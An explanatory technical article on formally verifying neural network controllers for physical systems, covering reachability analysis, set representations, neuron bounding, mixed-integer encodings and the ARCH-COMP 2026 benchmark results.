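# The scale gap between neural controllers that can be formally verified and those that run on real hardware

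## What does it mean to prove that a neural controller is safe?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as a thermostat or the software that keeps a drone level. A neural controller does this with a neural network trained from data or by trial and error, instead of a formula written by an engineer. Such networks often perform very well, but nobody can look at a few thousand trained numbers and tell what the machine will do in every situation it might meet.

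Formal verification is an attempt to settle that question by mathematical proof. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as proving that an existing program satisfies a specification, a precise statement of how the program should behave. Hardware makers already use such proofs extensively. The proofs are harder for a program that controls a physical machine, because the machine's position and speed vary continuously and each command changes what the program will measure next.

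### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a car or a cloud of plasma. Sensors measure the plant, the network computes a command from the measurements, and actuators such as motors or brakes carry the command out. The plant moves, the sensors measure it again, and so on round. On paper the plant is a differential equation,

$$x' = f(x, u),$$

in which $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command and $x'$ is the rate at which the state changes. The state is a list of numbers that holds everything about the present that bears on what the plant does next. For a simple pendulum, the angle and the angular velocity are enough.

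The plant moves continuously, but the network produces a new command $u$ only at each tick of a clock, and the actuators hold that $u$ until the next tick. One such cycle is a control step. Holding the command in this way can change whether the controller meets its specification. ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition in which research groups run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) records that three tools proved a pendulum controller correct with the command held for 0.05 seconds at a time. A fourth tool, immrax, supports only commands that vary continuously, and in that setting the same network violated its specification.

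Sensors often do not measure the state directly. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained networks to steer a small racing car along a hallway. The car's state has four numbers: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. Instead of these, the network receives an observation, which is the distance to the nearest wall along each beam of a laser scanner (LiDAR). A full scan has 1,081 beams. Proving anything about this car requires another equation, $y = h(x)$, that gives the sensor readings $y$ for each state $x$. If the hallway has straight walls, we can derive this equation using trigonometry. The command is then $u = \pi(h(x))$, where $\pi$ is the network, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning.

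### A car that keeps its distance

One of the ARCH-COMP benchmarks is a car that follows another car on a straight road. The state has six numbers, the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Each car's acceleration $a$ follows its command $u$ with a lag and a little air drag:

$$a' = -2a + 2u - 0.0001\,v^2,$$

with $v$ for the speed. Ten times a second the network receives five numbers (the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed) and returns an acceleration command. Then the lead car brakes.

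A proof requires fixing where the cars start, what counts as safe and how long they must stay safe. The possible starting states are called the initial set. In this one, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car starts between 10 and 11 metres along at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The specification requires the gap between them to stay at or above 10 metres plus the distance the following car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed, or about 52 metres at the start. The proof covers only the first five seconds, or 50 control steps, a period called the horizon.

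The initial set contains infinitely many starting states, so no one can test them all. Instead, one tries to compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at time $t$ after starting anywhere in the initial set. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, include disturbances in the definition, so if a gust of wind can take any value in some range, the reachable set contains the outcome of every gust in that range. They also explain why nobody computes the set exactly in general. For many types of system, whether a given state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in a finite number of steps in all cases.

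Tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and usually some states that can never occur. The check itself is short. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write it as

$$R_N \subseteq G \quad\text{and}\quad R_t \cap A_t = \emptyset \ \text{ for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } N,$$

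where $R_t$ is the computed set at step $t$, $G$ is a goal region that the system must have reached by the end, and $A_t$ is the region to avoid. (The following car has no goal region, so only the second condition applies to it.) If even the enlarged sets pass, the true ones must. A method with this property is sound, in that it never declares an unsafe system safe. For the car, a tool computes a lower bound on the gap and an upper bound on the required distance at every moment, and the proof goes through if the two never meet. All four tools in the 2026 competition managed this, the slowest in about three seconds, although immrax again proved it for a continuously varying command.

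### What a proof adds to testing

A thousand safe simulations show only that the controller is safe from the thousand starting states tested. It could still fail from states between them, and those failures can be very hard to find.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which 45 small networks replace a huge lookup table and issue a turn advisory every second. They simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. When the two aircraft were also closing in altitude, the 150 million runs produced seven collisions (0.07 per batch), so at least 93 batches had none. The system was still unsafe, and a search that worked backwards from the collision states usually found a genuine failure within a minute. The search also found a collision at 964 feet per second, whereas the aircraft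 never flew faster than 343 in the simulated collisions with closing altitude.

Bak and Tran also proved, in about 32 minutes, that no collision could occur for aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, with the intruder at any speed within its operating range and any angle of approach. The proof holds for a version of the system that rounds the state to a grid before the networks run. It also assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

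A proof covers every start only for the system as modelled. For two of the racing-car controllers that Ivanov and colleagues trained, a tool had proved that the car would keep at least 0.3 metres from the walls. In a real hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, each controller finished nine runs out of ten without hitting a wall. With the surfaces uncovered, one finished none of its ten runs safely and the other finished two. Beams had bounced off shiny surfaces and come back as if no wall were there. The proofs were correct for the model, but the model contained no reflections. Five other verified controllers, trained with a different algorithm, managed nine safe runs in ten in the same uncovered hallway. The only hint of this difference had come during verification, when the tool had to divide the range of starting positions into finer pieces for the two controllers that later crashed.

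Althoff and colleagues describe a partial remedy called conformance checking. Engineers test whether all recorded behaviour of the real machine falls within what the model allows, and widen the model where it doesn't. This helps a good deal, but the recordings are a finite sample, so this step still relies on testing.

A sound proof can also fail to hold on the computer that runs the network. Verifiers typically bound the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every operation, and the order of operations depends on the hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) designed networks to mislead verifiers by detecting such details and changing their behaviour accordingly, and they succeeded against every verifier they tested. For an ordinarily trained controller, rounding is probably a much smaller problem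 than shiny walls, but it means that a proof usually covers an idealised network as well as an idealised plant.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verification tool can return one of three verdicts. "Verified" means that the over-approximation satisfies the specification, so the modelled system does too. "Falsified" means that the tool has found at least one counterexample, a starting state from which the system breaks the specification. Ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors, so when a simulation run breaks the specification, CORA's developers repeat it with guaranteed bounds before they call the system falsified.

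"Unknown" covers everything else. Typically the computed set has grown until it overlaps the unsafe region, and the tool cannot determine whether the overlapping states can occur or were added by the approximation. Sometimes the tool has run out of time. In both cases the controller may be safe.

In the ARCH-COMP quadrotor benchmark, a network has to bring a small four-rotor aircraft to a set height and hold it there, starting from positions and velocities that each range from −0.4 to 0.4. The tool JuliaReach returned "unknown", although simulations looked fine. CORA proved the same controller correct in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach proved it in just under an hour after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower in each of six dimensions, which is a trillionth of the volume. Its "unknown" reflected the limited precision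 of its method on this problem. Whether a spacecraft-docking controller in the same competition is safe remains an open question, because no tool has produced a proof for the full initial set or a counterexample.

Tests on real hardware suggest the same thing, though the results are noisy. For four of the racing-car controllers, verification reached the ten-hour time limit without a proof. In the uncovered hallway, two of these four drove safely in eight runs out of ten, far better than the two verified controllers that crashed. Of the other two, one drove safely in four runs and the other in none.

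### The network alone and the network in the loop

Much of what is called neural network verification leaves out the plant. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) distinguish open-loop from closed-loop verification in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*. Open-loop verification checks whether the network's outputs have some property for every input in a given set. Closed-loop verification treats the network as the controller of a dynamical system and checks whether that system reaches its goal and stays out of unsafe regions.

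An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network. One such property of the aircraft system is that the network commands a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran point out that proving this does not show that the aircraft avoid each other, since that depends on how the aircraft responds to the turn and on what the networks advise a second later. In one of their counterexamples, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. Only an analysis that follows both aircraft over time can rule out such a case.

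Following the possible states over time also makes the closed-loop problem hard. Each step's computed set is the starting point for the next, so approximation error introduced at step 3 is still there at step 30, and is often larger. In an open-loop check, the error passes through the network only once.

### How big is a verification problem?

Network size is only one of at least six quantities that matter when comparing verified and deployed controllers. The table gives six of them for the distance-keeping car and for the largest racing-car network that Ivanov and colleagues could verify. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

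| Measure | What it counts | Distance-keeping car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | hidden units of the network | 100 | 256 |
| Parameters | trained weights and biases | about 1,800 | about 19,500 |
| Network inputs | numbers that the network receives at each step | 5 | 21 |
| State dimension | numbers in the plant's state | 6 | 4 |
| Control steps | horizon divided by the length of one step | 50 | 70 |
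| Width of the initial set | range of starting states | 20 m and 1 m in the two positions, 0.2 m/s in each speed | 20 cm across the hallway |

Neurons and parameters are easy to confuse, and comparing one network's neurons with another's parameters can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The parameters are the weights and biases. Every connection has its own weight, so the parameter count depends on how the neurons are arranged. One ARCH-COMP controller has 500 neurons in a single layer and about 3,500 parameters, while the docking controller has 512 neurons in two layers and about 67,600 parameters.

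A network's size does not by itself determine how long verification takes. ARCH-COMP includes two controllers for a navigating robot that have the same architecture, with 128 neurons each, and the same plant and initial set, but were trained differently. CORA needed 412 seconds for the conventionally trained network and 2.3 seconds for the one trained to be robust to uncertainty in the state. With the racing car, the network took up roughly a tenth of the verification time. Most of the rest was spent on the hallway and the laser beams, because a beam that might hit either of two walls splits the problem into separate cases.

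Systems with more state variables are not always harder to verify. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) analysed a model of heat diffusion with one billion state variables. The model is linear and has no neural network. Its starting states vary in only a few directions, and its specification depends on only a few combinations of variables. The method also relies on ordinary numerical accuracy rather than guaranteed bounds. Nonlinear plants with a dozen variables can be much harder to verify.

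Headlines tend to omit the number of control steps and the width of the initial set. Any controller becomes easier to verify as its initial set shrinks, and for a single starting state the proof is little more than a careful simulation. More steps give the padding more chances to grow. The cart-and-pole benchmark has just four state variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools fail on it. Only CORA returned a proof, for an initial set cut to 40 per cent of its width in each dimension, or under 3 per cent of its volume. The plasma controller on the TCV fusion device in Lausanne runs at 10,000 steps per second, so 500 steps would cover a twentieth of a second of its operation.

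## How do tools compute every state a controlled system can reach?

Most closed-loop tools repeat the same calculation at every control step until the end of the horizon. They differ mainly in how they store the sets, which strongly affects how quickly the padding grows.

### One control step

Suppose a tool has a set $R_k$ that contains every state the system could be in at step $k$. Kochdumper and colleagues give the rest of the cycle as a short algorithm, which they built into the tool CORA:

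1. Pass $R_k$ through the network, layer by layer, to get a set that contains every command the network could issue.
2. Pair the states with the commands to get a set of possible combinations $(x, u)$.
3. Move the plant forward by one control step. The command stays fixed until the next tick, so the tool treats $u$ as an extra state variable and solves $x' = f(x, u)$, $u' = 0$ from all the pairs at once.
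4. Discard the commands and keep the states, which form $R_{k+1}$.

The third step produces two sets, one for the next tick and one for all the time until then. The tool needs the second set to check safety, since a car can clip a wall between two ticks and be clear of it at both.

Networks and nonlinear plants usually turn a simple set into a complicated one, so the tool has to enclose the result in a simpler set, which adds padding at steps 1 and 3. Step 2 can add the most error, even though it looks harmless.

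### Four ways to store a set

Tools describe a set of states by a formula with a limited number of coefficients. The simplest is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each of the $n$ state variables:

$$[l_1, h_1] \times \dots \times [l_n, h_n].$$

A box in $n$ dimensions takes only $2n$ numbers to describe, and arithmetic with it is very fast. However, it can't represent the fact that two variables rise and fall together. If the possible positions and speeds of a car lie along a diagonal line, the smallest box around them is a rectangle, and the car can never reach most of it.

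A zonotope can record such links, as long as they are linear:

$$\{\, c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_p g_p \;:\; -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1 \,\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre, and each vector $g_i$, or generator, is a direction in which the set extends. If position and speed both depend on $\alpha_1$, they change together. To apply a matrix to a zonotope, a tool multiplies the centre and every generator by it. The result is exact, so the weighted sums inside a network add no padding. Storing a zonotope takes $n(p+1)$ numbers, but the number of generators, $p$, tends to grow because almost every approximation adds one. Tools have to merge generators from time to time, which adds padding. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) describes a method that keeps the amount of computation fixed by limiting how many of the $\alpha$'s, or "symbols",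 the tool keeps.

Zonotopes are always convex, whereas the set of outputs of a network can be bent. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which allow products and powers of the factors:

$$\Big\{\, c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big) g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j d_j \;:\; \alpha_k, \beta_j \in [-1, 1] \Big\}.$$

The exponents $E_{ki}$ are whole numbers. With one factor, the points $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$ trace an arc of a parabola, and any zonotope around this arc also contains a lot of empty space. Each $\beta$ appears in only one term, and the $\beta$ terms hold the approximation errors. The number of terms grows quickly from layer to layer. Squaring an expression with $h$ terms in the $\alpha$'s creates $h(h+1)/2$ products, so a layer that keeps the old terms and adds these turns 10 terms into 65, and a second layer turns 65 into 2,210 (before the tool merges duplicates).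 Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend shrinking the expression after each layer of a deep network. Finding the exact limits of such a set also takes too much computation to do for every neuron, so CORA uses a quick formula that gives slightly wider limits.

The fourth representation, the Taylor model, is a polynomial plus a small box:

$$\{\, p(\alpha) + r \;:\; \alpha \in [-1, 1]^m,\ r \in I \,\}.$$

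This form suits differential equations. A tool expands the solution in powers of time and of the starting state, drops the terms above some degree, and uses the remainder $I$ as a guaranteed bound on what it dropped. A full polynomial of degree three in 12 variables has 455 coefficients for each state variable, which is a reason to keep the degree low. JuliaReach used polynomials that were first-degree in the state on all ten benchmarks for which Sasaki and colleagues list its settings.

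Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes differ mainly in how they store the remainder. A Taylor model stores it in a box, which loses any link between the errors in two variables, while a polynomial zonotope stores it in the $\beta$ terms, which can preserve that link. Kochdumper and colleagues report that the remainders grew rapidly in Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, two earlier tools based on Taylor models, but not in CORA.

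### Bounding one neuron

After computing the weighted sum, each neuron applies its nonlinear function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose the tool has bounded $z$ between $a$ and $b$. If $a \ge 0$, the output is $z$, and if $b \le 0$, it is zero, so neither case introduces error. The difficult case is $a < 0 < b$, where the graph has a corner inside the range.

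The graph is convex, so the straight line that joins its two ends, $(a, 0)$ and $(b, b)$, lies on or above it. This line has slope $\lambda = b/(b-a)$, which is between 0 and 1. A parallel line through the origin lies on or below the graph, because $\lambda z \le z$ when $z$ is positive and $\lambda z \le 0$ when it is negative. Together these give

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \lambda z - \lambda a.$$

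In a zonotope, the neuron's output becomes the middle of this band plus one new factor for the uncertainty:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mu = \frac{-ab}{2(b-a)}, \qquad -1 \le \varepsilon \le 1.$$

For inputs between −1 and 1, $\lambda$ is 1/2 and $\mu$ is 1/4, so the band is 1/2 high. The polynomial version replaces the straight line with a parabola, $(z+1)^2/4$ for this range. The true output is never above the parabola and at most 1/4 below it, so the band is half as high.

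The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1, since all of these stay below the graph. It doesn't have to be parallel to the upper line.

### A two-neuron example

Take a plant with one state variable that grows by a fifth at each step if nobody controls it:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.2\,x_k + u_k.$$

The controller is a network with two hidden neurons,

$$u = -0.7\,\text{ReLU}(x) + 0.7\,\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

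One neuron handles positive $x$ and the other negative $x$, and together they compute $u = -0.7x$. The true system is therefore $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$. Starting anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

Now do the same with boxes. If $x$ lies in $[-r, r]$, each neuron's output lies in $[0, r]$, so $u$ lies in $[-0.7r,\ 0.7r]$. This is the best possible range for $u$. The plant adds a number from $[-1.2r,\ 1.2r]$ to a number from $[-0.7r,\ 0.7r]$, and the box for the next state is

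$$[-1.9r,\ 1.9r].$$

The box grows by a factor of 1.9 per step. After ten steps its half-width is $1.9^{10}$, or about 613, which is more than 600,000 times the true half-width. The error comes entirely from how the box pairs states with commands. Its upper end combines $x = r$ with the command $u = 0.7r$, but the network issues that command only when $x = -r$.

To avoid this, the tool has to keep $u$ as a function of $x$. If it stores $u = -0.7x$, the plant equation becomes $1.2x - 0.7x = 0.5x$ and the error disappears.

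A real tool has to derive this function from the neurons. With the parallel-line bound, each neuron adds an uncertainty of $\pm r/4$, and the command is $u = -0.7x \pm 0.35r$. The link between $x$ and $u$ is now correct, but the $\pm 0.35r$ of slack means the half-width is multiplied by 0.85 at each step instead of 0.5. The parabola halves the slack and lowers the factor to 0.675.

There are two easy ways to remove the rest. One is to cut the initial set at $x = 0$. On each side one neuron is off and the other passes its input straight through, so both are exact. The other is to give the lower lines a slope of 1. The upper bound on the command is then $u \le -1.05x + 0.35r$, and adding $1.2x$ gives

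$$x_{k+1} \le 0.15x + 0.35r \le 0.5r.$$

| Method | Growth per step | Half-width after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, no link between $x$ and $u$ | 1.9 | 613 |
| Link kept, parallel lines | 0.85 | 0.197 |
| Link kept, parabola | 0.675 | 0.020 |
| Link kept, cut at zero or lower slope 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The choice of slope shows why analysing the network and the plant separately is hard. A lower slope of 0 gives the tightest limits on the command itself, the correct range of $\pm 0.7r$. In the loop, however, that slope makes the computed set grow by a factor of 1.2 at every step. A slope of 1 gives much looser limits on the command when $x$ is at the far end of its range, but it is exact at the end that determines the next state.

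### How four tools join the network to the plant

The tools in the 2026 competition keep this link in different ways. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both halves of the problem. The network's output command set still contains the same $\alpha$'s as its input state set, and CORA keeps them shared when it pairs the two sets.

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it must convert the set twice in every control step. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021) warn in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that each conversion can lose information about which variables depend on which, and that the accumulated error soon makes the result useless. JuliaReach uses their algorithm for chaining the two representations, but Kochdumper and colleagues, who have a competing tool, report that JuliaReach still loses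 dependencies when it encloses a Taylor model in a zonotope.

CROWN-Reach extends a successful verifier for networks on their own. For a given set of states it computes two linear functions of $x$, one below the network's output and one above it:

$$\underline{W}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; \overline{W}x + \overline{b}.$$

It then combines these functions symbolically with the Taylor models that describe the plant, which preserves the linear part of the link. The network calculation runs on graphics processors and can handle very large networks, but the Taylor model calculations run on ordinary processors and don't get faster when the network calculation does.

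immrax turns the question about sets into a question about a single trajectory. In the simplest version, it builds a larger system whose variables are the lower and upper limits of the original ones, with equations chosen so that the true state always stays between them. Solving this system once gives a box around every trajectory. immrax also has a version that moves a polytope, a set with flat faces, along a central trajectory. The approach is very fast. On its continuously varying version of the distance-keeping car, it took 0.12 seconds.

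In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) see a trade-off among these designs. CORA can analyze the network and plant together, but only with methods made for plants. CROWN-Reach and immrax can use the much faster methods made for networks, but must then translate between two kinds of description.

### Mixed-integer methods

The four tools above propagate sets of states forward in time. Another family of tools writes the network and the plant as one optimisation problem and uses a solver to find the largest and smallest possible value of each state variable at the next step.

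A ReLU neuron with input $z$ between $a < 0$ and $b > 0$ fits into such a problem exactly. It needs one extra variable $s$, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities for the output $y$:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le b\,s, \qquad y \le z - a(1 - s).$$

If $s = 1$, the second and fourth inequalities force $y = z$. If $s = 0$, the first and third force $y = 0$. The inequalities therefore allow only the neuron's exact output. However, the solver may have to try both values of $s$ for every such neuron, and $v$ neurons have up to $2^v$ combinations. For the 100 neurons of the distance-keeping car, that would be about $10^{30}$ combinations, although good solvers rule out most of them early.

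Tools also have to replace the plant's equations with linear pieces. The OVERT method does this for functions of one variable, such as a cosine. Where the function is convex, it bounds the function with connected chords above and connected tangents below, choosing the joints to minimize the area between them. Using more pieces tightens the bounds but makes the resulting problem larger.

Products of several variables, such as a simple car's speed in one direction, $v\cos\theta$, are harder. The older tool, OVERTVerify, leaves the multiplication in the problem as a constraint. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) instead lays a grid over the variables, bounds the product on each cell, and joins the bounds into upper and lower surfaces made of flat pieces. Its tool, OvertPoly, uses additional 0-or-1 variables to choose the piece. The paper reports that OvertPoly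 outperforms OVERTVerify and CORA on a set of benchmarks.

The same variable $x$ appears in the network's inequalities and in the plant's, so the solver can't combine $x = r$ with the command for $x = -r$. In the two-neuron example, it finds the exact factor of 0.5 per step. In systems with several state variables, it loses precision because it returns separate limits for each variable. Together these limits form a box, and the next step starts from that box without any record of how the variables were linked.

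To avoid this, OvertPoly can put several steps into one problem and compute limits on the states only at the end. This is called symbolic reachability, and boxing the states after each step is called concrete reachability. Symbolic problems grow quickly. The unicycle benchmark's network has 500 neurons, so ten steps in one problem involve up to 5,000 binary choices for the network alone.

The exact encoding also works only for networks built from linear pieces, which excludes the many controllers that use sigmoid or tanh functions. OvertPoly advances time in discrete steps of length $\delta$, each adding $\delta$ times the current rate of change to the state. These steps only approximate the differential equation, and the proof doesn't cover the time between them. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach bound the continuous motion instead.

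### Cutting up the initial set

When a computed set is too large for a proof, almost every tool can split the initial set into pieces and run the whole analysis on each one. The full set is verified if every piece is.

Splitting works because smaller sets cause smaller errors. Halving the width of a ReLU neuron's input range halves the height of the band around it. Many input ranges also stop straddling zero, so the tool can represent those neurons exactly. The pieces don't depend on one another, so a tool can process them in parallel.

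The amount of computation depends on how many starting coordinates the tool has to cut. Cutting each of $d$ coordinates into $m$ parts gives $m^d$ pieces. With ten parts per coordinate, two coordinates give 100 pieces and six give a million.

Developers try to limit the number of pieces by cutting only some variables, as in CROWN-Reach's quadrotor proof, which used 1,024 pieces. Six of the aircraft's 12 state variables start at exactly zero and need no cutting. Of the other six, CROWN-Reach cut the three positions into eight parts each and one velocity into two, and left the other two velocities whole. Cutting all six into eight parts would give 262,144 pieces, and the run would take about ten days at the same rate.

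The number of pieces also depends on the controller. CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces for the conventionally trained navigation controller and 25 for the one trained to be robust. The number is less useful for comparing tools, because the tool that uses fewer pieces varies by problem. On one controller for a cart with a rotating weight, JuliaReach used 240 pieces and CROWN-Reach used 12, but on a double pendulum JuliaReach used 72 and CROWN-Reach used 225.

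Splitting works poorly when a tool has lost the link between state and command. In the two-neuron example, a small box still becomes 1.9 times as wide at each step, however small it is. Showing just that the state is back within $[-1, 1]$ after ten steps would take more than 600 pieces. For six independent copies of the system in one joint state, it would take about $5 \times 10^{16}$. A tool that keeps the link can show this without splitting.

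Where the cuts go also matters. A single cut at zero makes the example exact, while a cut at 0.5 leaves one piece that still straddles the corner. Symbolic zonotopes keep the symbols of the initial set throughout the control loop, so a tool can identify which starting coordinates contribute most to the width of a later set and cut those. Tools can also split on the neurons instead of the starting states. CLIPPER, the method in *Closing the Loop*, splits on both the neurons and the plant's states.

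### Working from both ends

The last steps of a long horizon are often the hardest. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) try to avoid some of these steps by also working backwards from the goal or the unsafe region.

In the two-neuron example, suppose the goal is to be in $[-0.1,\ 0.1]$ after four steps. We work backwards from this goal and find that the states that reach it in exactly three steps are those in $[-0.8,\ 0.8]$. One step forward from $[-1, 1]$ leads to $[-0.5,\ 0.5]$. This interval lies inside $[-0.8,\ 0.8]$, so the proof is complete after one forward step and three backward ones.

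Disturbances complicate the backward computation because the same starting state can lead to several outcomes. For a goal, FABRIC needs the states that reach it under every possible disturbance, and the computed set may leave out some of these states but must not include any others. For an unsafe region, it needs all the states that could reach the region under some disturbance, so the computed set may include extra states but must not leave any out. The system avoids the unsafe region if no forward set overlaps it and the last forward set overlaps none of the backward sets.

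FABRIC uses OvertPoly's encoding in reverse to find the states that may reach a region in one step. It constrains the next state to lie in the region and solves for the smallest and largest value of each current state variable. At first, the current state can be anywhere in the operating range, which makes the plant's bounds loose. The solution gives a smaller box, and FABRIC restricts the problem to it, recomputes the bounds and solves again. On a model of a rotating rigid body with six state variables, this refinement made the computed set about 200 times smaller by volume.

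The states that must reach a goal are harder to find. The most successful of FABRIC's three methods samples points from the larger set above, keeps those that lead into the goal, and finds a large box among them. Because sampling doesn't test the points in between, FABRIC then checks the box with an ordinary forward analysis. If the check fails, it shrinks the box and tries again. This took about an hour and a half for five backward steps of the rotating body.

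FABRIC's benefit depended on the problem. On the unicycle benchmark, it analysed 47 of the 50 steps forwards and three backwards. With a controller of 1,000 neurons, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 385 seconds to prove that the unicycle reaches its goal and 409 to prove that it avoids the unsafe region, so it was 3.7 times faster even for both proofs together. On the easier cart benchmark, forward analysis took two or three seconds and FABRIC was three to five times slower on each property. On the rotating body, FABRIC was about 1.7 times faster for the unsafe region but slower for the goal, and proving both took up to twice as long as forward analysis alone. Users currently have to choose the number of backward steps themselves.

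## What have closed-loop tools proved so far?

The yearly ARCH-COMP report is the fullest record of what closed-loop tools have proved. In 2026 its category for neural controllers had four entrants (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks. The organisers ran every tool on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory, so the running times are roughly comparable. All 12 benchmarks were carried over from 2025, and the teams choose their tools' settings for each one, so someone who tries a new controller will probably get worse results at first.

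Some benchmarks include several controllers or starting conditions, so there are 23 separate problems. At least one tool proved the specification for the full initial set in 14 of them, and at least one found a counterexample for seven others. The remaining two, spacecraft docking and the cart and pole, are unresolved. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of the 23, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15, while immrax reported on only six. These verdicts have hardly changed since 2025.

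The table gives the results by benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues leave out the layer sizes of several networks, and Kochdumper and colleagues give the sizes for three of those networks. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes. If a tool is missing from a row, no result was reported for it on that benchmark.

| Benchmark | States | Hidden layers | Parameters | Steps | Verified | Falsified | No verdict |
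|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-keeping car | 6 | 5 × 20 | 1,821 | 50 | all four | | |
| Cart with rotating weight, large network | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20,801 | 20 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | | |
| Same cart, two small networks | 4 | 3 × 20 | 961 each | 10 | all four | | |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 3,502 | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | | |
| Aircraft climb advisories, eight cases | 3 | 5 × 20, nine networks | 1,949 each | 10 | three cases: CORA, CROWN-Reach; JuliaReach two of them | five cases: CORA, CROWN-Reach; JuliaReach two of them | |
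| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 751 | 20 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | immrax | |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | not stated | | 20 | CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | | CORA |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | not stated | | 20 | | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | |
| Airplane | 12 | 3 × 100 | 22,106 | 20 | | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | |
| Rotating rigid body (attitude control) | 6 | 3 × 64 | 8,963 | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach | | immrax (conflicting reports) |
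| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 9,347 | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | | JuliaReach |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 67,586 | 40 | | | CORA, JuliaReach |
| Navigating robot, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 4,610 | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach | | JuliaReach |
| Navigating robot, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 4,610 | 30 | all four | | |
| Cart and pole | 4 | not stated | | 500 | CORA, for a smaller initial set | | CROWN-Reach |

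### The size of the largest proofs

Sasaki and colleagues describe the networks as fairly simple. None has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The largest single network, in the docking benchmark, has 512 neurons, and only the nine aircraft advisory networks together, with 900, come close to a thousand. The airplane benchmark has the most inputs and outputs, with 12 and 6. The advisory networks each have nine outputs, but these are scores for nine possible advisories and lead to a single command.

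The ceiling is lower if we count only completed proofs for the full initial set. Among these, the controller with the most parameters, about 20,800, is for the cart with a rotating weight, but this plant has only four state variables and the proof covers only 20 steps. The quadrotor has the most state variables and ties for the most steps, but its controller has fewer than half as many parameters. The unicycle's controller has the most neurons, but they are in one layer and have only about 3,500 parameters. No proof in the competition is large on all of these measures.

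Work outside the competition goes somewhat further on individual measures, but stays within the same order of magnitude. The racing-car network from the first section took 21 inputs and ran for 70 steps, and FABRIC's unicycle controller had 1,000 neurons.

The benchmarks are also easier than real control problems in ways the table doesn't show. Six of the 12 include networks trained to copy an existing controller. The organisers describe only the docking and navigation networks as products of reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error. All the benchmarks assume perfect sensors. The only disturbances are the pilot's choices in the advisory benchmark and an error of at most 0.0001 in the unicycle's acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes over time.

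### The quadrotor

The quadrotor is probably the most demanding benchmark that any tool has fully verified. Its 12 state variables are three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rates of rotation. Ten times a second, the network receives all 12 and returns three commands, which set the total thrust and two of the three torques. The third torque, which would rotate the aircraft about its vertical axis, is fixed at zero.

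The aircraft starts at an altitude between −0.4 and 0.4. The controller must bring it to between 0.94 and 1.06 and hold it there, within a five-second horizon. The specification restricts nothing else, so a controller could pass while the aircraft drifted sideways. The aircraft also starts exactly level and not rotating, and there is no wind.

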